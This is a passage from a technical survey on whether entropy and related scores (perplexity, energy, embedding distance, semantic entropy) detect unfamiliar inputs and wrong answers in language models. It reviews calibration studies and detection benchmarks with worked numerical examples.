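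They also measured entropy on the text of the prompts themselves, using competition maths like the training data and IF-Eval, an unrelated instruction-following test. Entropy fell on both, but by a larger proportion on the maths prompts. This is one of the few measurements of how reinforcement learning affects familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently, and it suggests that the two still differ in entropy after training. However, they report the fall only relative to the starting value, so the absolute difference could still have shrunk. If entropy fell from 1.0 to 0.6 nats on maths and from 2.0 to 1.4 on instructions, the ratio would have grown but the difference would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.8. Prompt entropy also barely correlated with whether the model would get a problem right, averaging 0.07 across three maths benchmarks.

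Other developers have recorded similar declines. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a rapid fall in early experiments. The developers countered it by adding an entropy term to the loss, and test accuracy improved, so higher accuracy doesn't require a loss of entropy. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its original value during training, accuracy on competition problems also rose at least as much as it did without this control.

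Average entropy can also fall while a model becomes more uncertain about a few tokens. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a steady decline in average entropy between steps 140 and 220 in a model trained to reason about images. Over the same steps, tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more common, though they were still rare. An entropy of 6.8 is equivalent to an even choice among about 900 options. After reinforcement learning, a detector that uses the highest entropy in a response could therefore behave differently from one that uses the average. None of the measurements in these three technical reports compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

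### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model usually settles on its answer before it writes the final line, so the answer tokens have little entropy, however likely the answer is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, using the average probability of the answer tokens as a confidence score. For a model trained on maths, the score separated right from wrong answers to maths problems with an AUROC of only 0.52. For a model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the AUROC on HotpotQA questions was 0.72, but the scores were badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36.

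Entropy can be close to zero at the answer token within each response but high across responses to the same question. When Nakkiran and colleagues let pretrained models reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in other answers, so the models were underconfident.

### Restoring calibration

Several groups have tried to undo the damage, and some of them also tested the result on data unlike those used for the repair. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues instead changed the reward. Their model states a confidence q along with its answer, and earns

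R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, and stating 0.6 earns 0.36. In general, the best q is the true probability p, which earns p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with uncertainty targets derived from entropy.

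| Source | Similar data | ECE before → after | Different data | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | Three multiple-choice sets | 19.5% → 2.4% | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 12.1% → 6.9% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 37% → 3% | Six other question sets | 46% → 21% |
| *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* | TriviaQA and Natural Questions | 42.0% → 7.2% | GSM8K, school maths | 32.2% → 3.2% |

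In the row for Damani and colleagues, "before" refers to the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's ECE was 53% on HotpotQA and 40% on the other datasets. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore improved calibration on HotpotQA, the training task, but worsened it on the other datasets, which testing only on HotpotQA would not have revealed.

These repairs don't all change the same quantity. Xiao and colleagues changed the probabilities of the answer letters, which determine entropy. Damani and colleagues trained the model to state its confidence more accurately, which doesn't necessarily flatten its next-token distributions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards calibration in the distribution of meanings across repeated samples rather than in stated confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*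 (2025) uses the pretrained model's better calibration and needs no labelled answers. On medical questions, it cuts ECE from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The datasets labeled "different" in the table differ from the data used for the repair, but much of their material probably appeared in pretraining, and some of it is easy. Xiao and colleagues' repaired Llama model got 64% of the similar questions right and 80% of the ARC-Challenge questions. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was no higher than 0.67 on the similar questions and no lower than 0.73 on ARC-Challenge. The same calculation gives higher confidence on ARC-Challenge for two of the other three models. These three models were fairly well calibrated, and they were more confident on the data they had not been tuned on because those questions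 were easier.

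## How well entropy and related scores detect unfamiliar text

To test whether a score detects unfamiliar text, researchers usually train a language model on one dataset, mix held-out examples from that dataset with text from elsewhere, and check how well the score separates the two. Most of these studies report other scores instead of entropy, and a result for one score may not hold for another.

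### The rival scores

- **Perplexity** is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens in a text. If the average is 0.5 nats, the perplexity is e^0.5, or about 1.65. Researchers compute it either on the input or on the model's own output.
- **Energy** is log Σ exp(z_k), calculated from the logits z_k before softmax. The logits 5, 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of 5.07. Adding 100 to each raises the energy to 105.07 but leaves the entropy unchanged. Higher values should mean more familiar inputs.
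- **Embedding distance** measures how far a text's internal vector is from those of in-distribution texts. Cosine distance compares the directions of the vectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the average one, relative to how much in-distribution vectors vary in each direction. A squared difference of 4 counts as 1 in a direction with a variance of 4, but as 16 in a direction with a variance of 0.25.
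- **The likelihood ratio** compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text.

Output perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated, while entropy uses the whole distribution. If a generated token has a probability of 0.6, it adds 0.51 nats to the average behind perplexity, whether the other 0.4 belongs to one alternative or is spread over thousands. Embedding distance doesn't use output probabilities at all. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats it as a measure of familiarity, not of the model's confidence in its response.

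### Classifying text with a language model

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested Meta's LLaMA models before and after fine-tuning them to write the class label of a text. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Because labels such as "positive" can take several tokens, the researchers used only the probability of each label's first token. If two labels began with the same token, they renamed one.

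They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model separately on four datasets. 20 Newsgroups contains forum posts on 20 topics, and SST-2 contains film reviews. For both, the OOD texts came from other datasets. The banking and travel sets contain requests to a digital assistant, and half of the request types in each served as near-OOD data. The table lists the AUROC before and after fine-tuning:

| In-distribution data | MSP | Energy | Cosine distance |
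|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.441 → 0.959 | 0.571 → 0.968 | 0.998 → 0.993 |
| SST-2 | 0.905 → 0.947 | 0.368 → 0.961 | 0.990 → 0.993 |
| Banking | 0.720 → 0.936 | 0.722 → 0.930 | 0.891 → 0.964 |
| Travel | 0.584 → 0.942 | 0.637 → 0.948 | 0.887 → 0.978 |

Before fine-tuning, the model often failed to write a class name, so the probabilities of the label tokens carried little information about the input. Fine-tuning trained it to name the class with those tokens. On 20 Newsgroups, MSP's AUROC rose along with accuracy, from 0.756 at 46% accuracy with the smallest training set to 0.959 at 94% accuracy with the full set. Cosine distance detected far-OOD texts without fine-tuning, because the pretrained model's embeddings already separated the datasets.

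The remaining gap between MSP and cosine distance is larger than the AUROCs suggest. For the fine-tuned 20 Newsgroups model, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution posts would accept 20.7% of OOD texts with MSP, but only 0.7% with cosine distance. On the banking requests, the figures are 26.9% with MSP and 14.7% with cosine distance.

Liu and colleagues also found that long training could make detection worse again, especially for MSP and energy. The problem was worse when they replaced the model's usual output layer with a separate classifier. They attribute the decline to overfitting. Continued training probably makes outputs more peaked, as it did in the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues, and nothing in the training data prevents this on unfamiliar inputs.

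The study didn't test entropy. It adapted scores that were already standard for smaller text classifiers, and two of these, MSP and energy, need only one number per class. Using entropy would also require deciding whether to include the rest of the vocabulary, and including it would add uncertainty about how to word the label. With two classes, as in SST-2, entropy over the label tokens would rank inputs exactly as MSP does if both scores used probabilities rescaled to sum to one. With 20 classes, the rankings could differ, so the 0.959 for MSP is only a rough guide to how well entropy would have done.

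### Averaging over a sequence

A model produces a distribution at every token of a summary or translation, and a detector has to combine these into one score. The usual choice is the mean entropy, (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) for T tokens. The mean can largely hide a sharp rise in entropy at the one token that matters, as with the answer about Stephen King's first novel.

Averaged embeddings have the same problem. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give an example in which familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar ones have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses the average can't tell them apart. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight more heavily and includes Mahalanobis distance on averaged embeddings as a special case.

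For output probabilities, it is less clear what should replace the mean. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, tried the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of several scores over a sequence and got no useful results. But *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) finds that, for the related task of detecting false answers, the shape and tail of the entropy distribution provide information beyond the mean.

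### Summaries of unfamiliar articles

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on BBC news articles. They gave it Reddit posts, chat dialogues and articles from other publishers. The perplexity of its summaries overlapped heavily between familiar and unfamiliar sources. Perplexity was typically lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, so using it to detect them as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.424.

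This may be partly because the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary when given a CNN article. A model can assign high probability to every word of a stock sentence it has learned, so the sentence can have low perplexity even when it has nothing to do with the article.

In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of model and added entropy. All the scores below come from the output side of the model:

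| OOD text | Perplexity | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.417 | 0.598 | 0.627 | 0.935 |
| 38 news publishers | 0.529 | 0.769 | 0.874 | 0.944 |
| Reddit posts | 0.826 | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.987 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.779 | 0.871 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| Mean | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.964 |

Entropy beat perplexity on all four sets, so the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose carry information about familiarity. On average, unfamiliar articles ranked above familiar ones on entropy, as the flattening claim predicts. But Mahalanobis distance did better on every set, and entropy was little better than chance for CNN and the Daily Mail. With a threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles, entropy would miss 56% of the OOD texts on average, compared with 16% for AP-OOD.

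The AUROC also depends on how the distance is constructed. Ren and colleagues got 0.944 for CNN and the Daily Mail with an output Mahalanobis distance, far above the 0.627 in the table. They measured distance from the embeddings of human-written summaries, which may have made the model's bad summaries stand out more. They also proposed a relative version that subtracts the distance to a broad sample of web text, so that generally unusual text doesn't automatically count as OOD. This raised the AUROC to 0.958.

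### Translations

Hofmann and colleagues also trained an English-to-French translation model, again following the earlier study. The table compares the two studies on six of the eight OOD sets that they share:

| OOD text | Perplexity, Ren and colleagues | Perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues | Entropy, Hofmann and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT manuals and messages | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.749 | 0.911 |
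| Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Medical text | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.505 | 0.782 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.860 | 0.756 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.534 | 0.642 |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.710 | 0.497 |

In the 2026 study, entropy averaged 0.691 across all eight sets, compared with 0.723 for perplexity and 0.715 for Mahalanobis distance. Of all the methods tested, entropy did best on the Koran and the 2014 news, but it was no better than guessing on medical text.

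Entropy and perplexity perform better relative to embedding distance in translation than in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. The model's distribution over summaries is spread out even when the article is familiar, so a rise in entropy is easier to notice in translation. This is plausible, but it only concerns how entropy compares with other scores. Entropy's own average AUROC was lower for translation than for summarisation, perhaps because the OOD sentences differed less from the training data.

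The two perplexity columns are harder to reconcile. Ren and colleagues (2022) and Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on the same parallel text, but IT text and subtitles had lower perplexity than familiar text in the first study and much higher perplexity in the second. One difference is that Ren and colleagues trained for two million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Longer training may have made the model confident on short or formulaic sentences from any source, but neither study tested this. The comparison shows that whether an output-based score is higher or lower on unfamiliar text can depend on training details unrelated to that text.

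No score did well on the legal text, perhaps partly because the label "OOD" doesn't fit it well. Ren and colleagues found that the legal text shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so a detector that ranks it as familiar isn't necessarily wrong.

### Divergence from a uniform distribution

Darrin and colleagues tested a score more closely related to entropy. At each token, they measured the Rényi divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one, then averaged over the output. This divergence has a parameter α that controls how much weight unlikely tokens get. At α = 1 it equals log K − H, where K is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy, so a high divergence means low entropy.

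The language shifts in their tests included giving Catalan sentences to a model that translates Spanish. The domain shifts included medical and parliamentary text, and in the dialogue shifts, a chatbot trained for specific tasks received general conversation. In the last column, BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, translates several languages into English. German is the OOD language because BLOOMZ's developers did not specifically train it on German.

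| Score | Language shift | Domain shift | Dialogue shift | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Divergence from closest reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

In the three tests on specialised models, divergence from uniform was the best of the output-based scores that need no reference data. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether a higher divergence indicates familiar or unfamiliar input. Its detection rule flags outputs that are far from uniform, so OOD outputs should be more peaked. But its definition of AUROC counts a pair as correct when the in-distribution input has the higher divergence, so OOD outputs should be flatter. The AUROC of 0.95 therefore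 shows that the shape of the output distribution carries information about familiarity, but it is not clear evidence that outputs are flatter on unfamiliar text.

The Spanish model often copied Catalan sentences word for word, and it once answered a short sentence with a long string of the letter "a". Each token in a copy or a loop can be easy to predict from the previous ones, so peaked outputs are plausible here.

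The score in the last row averages the model's next-token distributions across an output and measures how far that average is from the closest one in a set of familiar inputs. An output can therefore count as unfamiliar because it is unusually flat, unusually peaked or spread over unusual words. This score did best on BLOOMZ, where divergence from uniform was close to chance.

Filtering out inputs that look unfamiliar doesn't always improve the remaining outputs. In the domain-shift tests, Darrin and colleagues set each threshold to remove about 20% of in-distribution sentences. With MSP, the OOD sentences that passed the filter had an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 33.4, compared with 43.3 for all OOD sentences, because the filter had removed many sentences that the model translated well.

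### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Some text is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning data. It may be long, contain rare names or have unusual spelling. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, remove much of this effect by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

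log S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

A high value means that fine-tuning did little to make the text more predictable. Here are three invented texts, with their total negative log probabilities in nats:

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, in-distribution | 900 | 780 | −120 |
| Long, OOD | 900 | 905 | +5 |
| Short, OOD | 60 | 61 | +1 |

The fine-tuned model's probabilities alone would make the short OOD text look by far the most familiar. The ratio separates both OOD texts from the in-distribution one, because length and general difficulty affect the two models similarly and mostly cancel out. The remaining difference comes from what the model learned in fine-tuning.

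Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data and the much shorter SST-2 reviews as OOD data, the 7-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.008 for raw likelihood and 1.000 for the ratio. Raw likelihood almost always rated the shorter texts as more familiar. The ratio also did better on near-OOD requests to digital assistants. On the full CLINC set, which includes the banking and travel requests, the AUROC was 0.821 for raw likelihood and 0.917 for the ratio.

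Cancelling general difficulty can also remove a useful signal. When the same Llama model was fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, raw likelihood detected spam with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the ratio. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to avoid filters. Both the base and fine-tuned models assign these misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels part of the evidence.

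Short questions were another problem. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on maths, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.130 for yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model write an answer and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.751. For a model fine-tuned on law, this version had an AUROC of 0.131 on the same questions, while the ratio for the answer without the question reached 0.888. Zhang and colleagues had no theoretical reason to choose one version in advance.

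The likelihood ratio measures unfamiliarity relative to the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. The entropy of the fine-tuned model's answer doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of unfamiliarity. If a maths model retains a well-known fact from pretraining, its output may be peaked on a question about that fact, even though the question is outside the fine-tuning distribution.

### Newer language models

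Few studies have directly compared entropy with embedding distance in large general-purpose models. Hofmann and colleagues leave this to future work. They point out that the training data are often secret, that text outside such a broad training distribution is hard to find, and that a model with several training stages has no single "in-distribution" to compare with.

Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, tested entropy on a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. With OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, as the in-distribution data, the entropy of the standard model's distribution over the vocabulary had an AUROC of 0.611 to 0.783, depending on the OOD data. Even at 0.783, entropy ranked more than a fifth of the pairs of in-distribution and OOD inputs in the wrong order. Li also replaced the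 router's fixed choices with probabilistic ones, which improved both in-distribution calibration and OOD detection. This is consistent with the calibration claim, but the new routing also changed the model in other ways, so the better calibration may not have caused the better detection.

When the training data are secret, researchers have to estimate which inputs are unfamiliar. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does this using the perplexity of the input text. For OLMo, a family of models with public pretraining data, it reaches consistent conclusions when it instead counts how often short word sequences occur in the data. Input perplexity may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well the training data cover a text. But high input perplexity doesn't mean the model's answer will have high entropy, since a strangely worded question can still have an obvious answer.

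Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on simple stories without typos. They then added typos to a growing share of the words, one per word. When every word had a typo, a sparse autoencoder found nearly 30% more active features in one of the model's middle layers than it did for clean text. They combined the rarity of the active features with the autoencoder's reconstruction error into an "energy score", which is unrelated to the energy computed from logits.

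Small changes of this kind also affect larger models. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano's fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. A useful detector would have to detect shifts that leave a question's topic and format unchanged.

### Length and direction

Embedding distance can also be unreliable. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several distance-based scores, mainly on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The "OOD" text in these tests was toxic, spam or otherwise unwanted text, which the model may well have seen in pretraining. One score detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but its AUROC fell to 0.530 when the spam and normal messages were of similar length, so most of its apparent success came from differences in length.

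The same check would be worthwhile for entropy. Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy per token rises as they generate more text, so averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. If unfamiliar prompts lead to longer answers, average entropy could separate them from familiar ones even if the model were no less certain at any position.

Saghir also found that distance can rank inputs backwards. On hate speech, with length matched, a classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from normal messages, using the same features, had an AUROC of 0.444, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The hateful messages were centred further from the reference point but clustered more tightly. For a one-dimensional example, suppose normal messages are centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and hateful ones at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean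 squared distance from 0 is 1 for the normal messages, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the hateful ones.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, got a very different result with Mahalanobis distance, which separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944. They used different embeddings and took their safe examples from instruction datasets for AI assistants, whereas many of their toxic examples came from online comments and social media posts. Some of the separation may therefore reflect the difference between instructions and comments. Saghir took normal and hateful messages from the same collection, which removes much of this difference and makes the task considerably harder.

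## When high entropy does not mean unfamiliar

Inputs with several good answers are another common cause of high entropy, even among texts matched for length. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) compares two medical questions. One asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and the only correct answer is insulin. The other asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. A model that has learned a great deal about both diseases should still have higher entropy on the second question, so a detector that treats high entropy as a sign of unfamiliarity would wrongly flag it.

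### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines the two by the effect of more data. Epistemic uncertainty about an input falls once the model trains on that input, but aleatoric uncertainty doesn't, because people would still give the input different labels. Unfamiliar inputs should have high epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of a single predictive distribution doesn't distinguish between the two.

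An ensemble offers a way to separate them. If M networks give the distributions p_1 to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, which researchers usually take as the aleatoric part. I is the mutual information between the output and the choice of network. It measures how much the networks disagree, and researchers take it as the epistemic part. Here are two images and an ensemble of two networks, with probabilities for the digits 4 and 9 and entropies in nats:

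| Image | Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy digit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Shoe | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The total entropy is the same for both images. The networks agree that the sloppy digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, but each is certain that the shoe is a different digit. Any one of these networks alone would give an entropy of 0.69 nats for the digit and zero for the shoe, although a detector of unfamiliar inputs should score the shoe higher.

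However, models can agree because they share the same ignorance, and they can disagree when the input is truly ambiguous. Suppose two models both guess evenly among all 365 days when asked for a stranger's birthday. Their predictions are identical, so the mutual information is zero and the formula counts all of their entropy as aleatoric, even though the stranger has only one birthday and a single document could settle it. Tomov and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which each network is certain of a different class and these classes really are equally likely. Mutual information is then as high as it can be, even though the average prediction is exactly right.

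### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothes

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to study ambiguity in familiar data. It combines ordinary handwritten digits with digits that have more than one plausible label. They trained classifiers on it and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, as OOD data. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing were arbitrary and overlapped with those for digits, so no threshold could separate clothing from digits.

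The density of the training data around an input's internal features worked better. Mukhoti and colleagues estimated it by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class. In a ResNet-18 trained so that distances between features roughly follow distances between images, the densities for digits and clothes didn't overlap, though they did in two older networks trained without this constraint. Density doesn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so the method uses density to decide whether an input is familiar and entropy to decide whether a familiar input is ambiguous. When the training set grew, density rose and entropy stayed about the same, as expected from the two definitions.

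Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty hurts active learning, where a model's scores determine which examples people label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five with the highest uncertainty from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Accuracy never got above about 50% when they measured uncertainty by softmax entropy, but it reached 70% after 240 labels when they used feature density. The difference was much smaller on a pool of only clear digits, where reaching 90% accuracy took 245 labels with entropy and 160 with density.

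They also argue that a single network's softmax entropy is inconsistent on OOD data, meaning that networks trained on the same data can give the same OOD input low, high or intermediate entropy. Part of the argument is a short proof. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy under an ensemble, the one with more mutual information must have a lower average member entropy. At least one member must therefore give that input, supposedly the less familiar one, the lower entropy, and the shoe and the sloppy digit are an extreme case of this.

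The proof applies only when the two inputs have similar predictive entropy, and they often don't. Suppose an OOD image has a predictive entropy of 1.6 nats and mutual information of 0.6, while a familiar image has 0.3 and 0.1. The average member entropies are then 1.0 and 0.2, and every member could rank the two correctly. The proof shows that individual networks can get the order wrong, but how often they do has to be measured. The rate probably depends on how many familiar inputs are ambiguous.

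### Several wordings and several answers

Ambiguity is much more common in language than in a set of clear digits. Suppose someone asks a model to name an animal that lives in the desert, and the model divides its probability evenly among eight suitable animals. Its entropy is 2.08 nats. If someone then asks for the mayor of a town barely covered in its training data, and the model divides its probability evenly between two names, its entropy is 0.69 nats, a third as high even though the question is less familiar.

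Wording is a further source of entropy. A model certain that the capital of France is Paris can still begin its answer in many ways, and each choice adds entropy that has nothing to do with geography. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to remove this part. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

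1. They sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a language model.
3. They add up the probability of each group and take the entropy over groups. If the token probabilities aren't available, they count the answers in each group instead.

Here are two invented sets of ten samples, with entropies in nats:

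| Question | Samples | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" 5, "It's Paris" 3, "France's capital Paris" 2 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Birthplace of an obscure painter | "Lyon" 5, "Nice" 3, "Lille" 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect wrong answers in 30 combinations of models and tasks. The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Longer texts needed an extra step, because a model continuing a biography may describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in another. That variation reflects the order of the facts rather than doubt about them. To separate the two, they split each biography into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy on those questions.

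Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but the grouping can go wrong. When asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out a more general problem, that two answers can be compatible without meaning the same thing. Semantic entropy removes the entropy due to wording, but it is still high when a model gives a variety of valid answers, such as different desert animals.

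*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that the semantic entropy of a single model is exactly the aleatoric term in the ensemble formula, so it excludes epistemic uncertainty. Estimating the epistemic term would require comparing many versions of the model, which takes a lot of computation with billions of parameters. Semantic entropy can still indicate missing knowledge, because a single model can learn to spread its probability when it lacks an answer, as in the birthday example.

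### Tests on questions with several valid answers

Tomov and colleagues explain why entropy works when there is only one right answer. They compare the model's distribution p over possible answers with the true distribution p*:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + D(p*‖p)

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty in the question, and the second, a KL divergence, is the model's epistemic error. If there is one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the error is −log p(right answer). In that case, high entropy guarantees a sizeable error. With four possible answers, for example, an entropy of at least 1.11 nats means no answer has a probability above 0.6, so the error is at least −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, but it makes a large one unlikely if the model is usually right.

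Neither argument holds when several answers are valid. One question from Tomov and colleagues asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and the true distribution of answers is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matches this distribution exactly has an entropy of 1.1 nats and no error. A model that gives 0.98 to heat and 0.01 to each of the others has an entropy of 0.11 nats and an error of 1.91. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's predicted distribution alone can distinguish between zero error and an error of at least log K, where K is the number of possible answers. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, the uncertainty scores they tested were close to random.

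This definition of error is strict, however. "Heat" is a correct answer, and few users would mind if a model always gave it. The true distributions also measure popularity, since they come from how often each answer appears alongside the question's subject in a body of text. The near-random results show that entropy doesn't track distance from these distributions, which is separate from whether it detects wrong answers.

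*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests for wrong answers directly. Its dataset has 539 groups of three related questions, all checked by people. The first has one valid answer and the second accepts any of several, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks some essential context, so the right response is to ask for clarification. The table lists how well four scores ranked right responses above wrong ones, averaged over five models, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect:

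| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 uncertainty scores in the study did worse on average when there was any source of uncertainty besides missing knowledge. If a model splits its probability evenly among N equally good answers, each has a probability of 1/N and a negative log probability of log N, so a model that knows two good answers looks less certain than one that knows only one. For two of the five models, however, a few scores did slightly better on questions with several answers. Performance also generally declined in a smaller test on the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which used only scores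 that don't need token probabilities.

When questions were ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Ambiguity therefore raises entropy when a model spreads its probability over several valid answers, but entropy can stay low when the model answers only one interpretation.

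The first problem is harder to see in some datasets. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) found that AUROC fell much more from single-answer to multiple-answer questions in its own dataset than in AmbigQA, an older collection of ambiguous questions. The paper's explanation is that most AmbigQA questions, although ambiguous, call for only one answer.

### Detecting wrong answers is a different task

A wrong answer doesn't always mean the input was unfamiliar. A model can make an arithmetic mistake on an ordinary school problem, and it can correctly answer a question about an unfamiliar subject if the prompt contains the answer. Even a perfect detector of wrong answers would flag the school problem and miss the question about the unfamiliar subject.

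This matters for interpreting the Calibrated Entropy Score, a method from *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. The method first collects the entropy of every token in a set of correct answers. For any value z, F(z) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of at most z. A new answer with mean token entropy h_mean and maximum token entropy h_max gets the score

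CES = √(F(h_mean) × F(h_max))

If the mean is higher than 50% of the reference tokens and the maximum is higher than 98%, the score is √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. Including the maximum helps when one uncertain word is surrounded by predictable ones. "Calibrated" here refers to the reference set, not to whether confidence matches accuracy. Another version needs no labels and builds the reference set from all answers, right or wrong.

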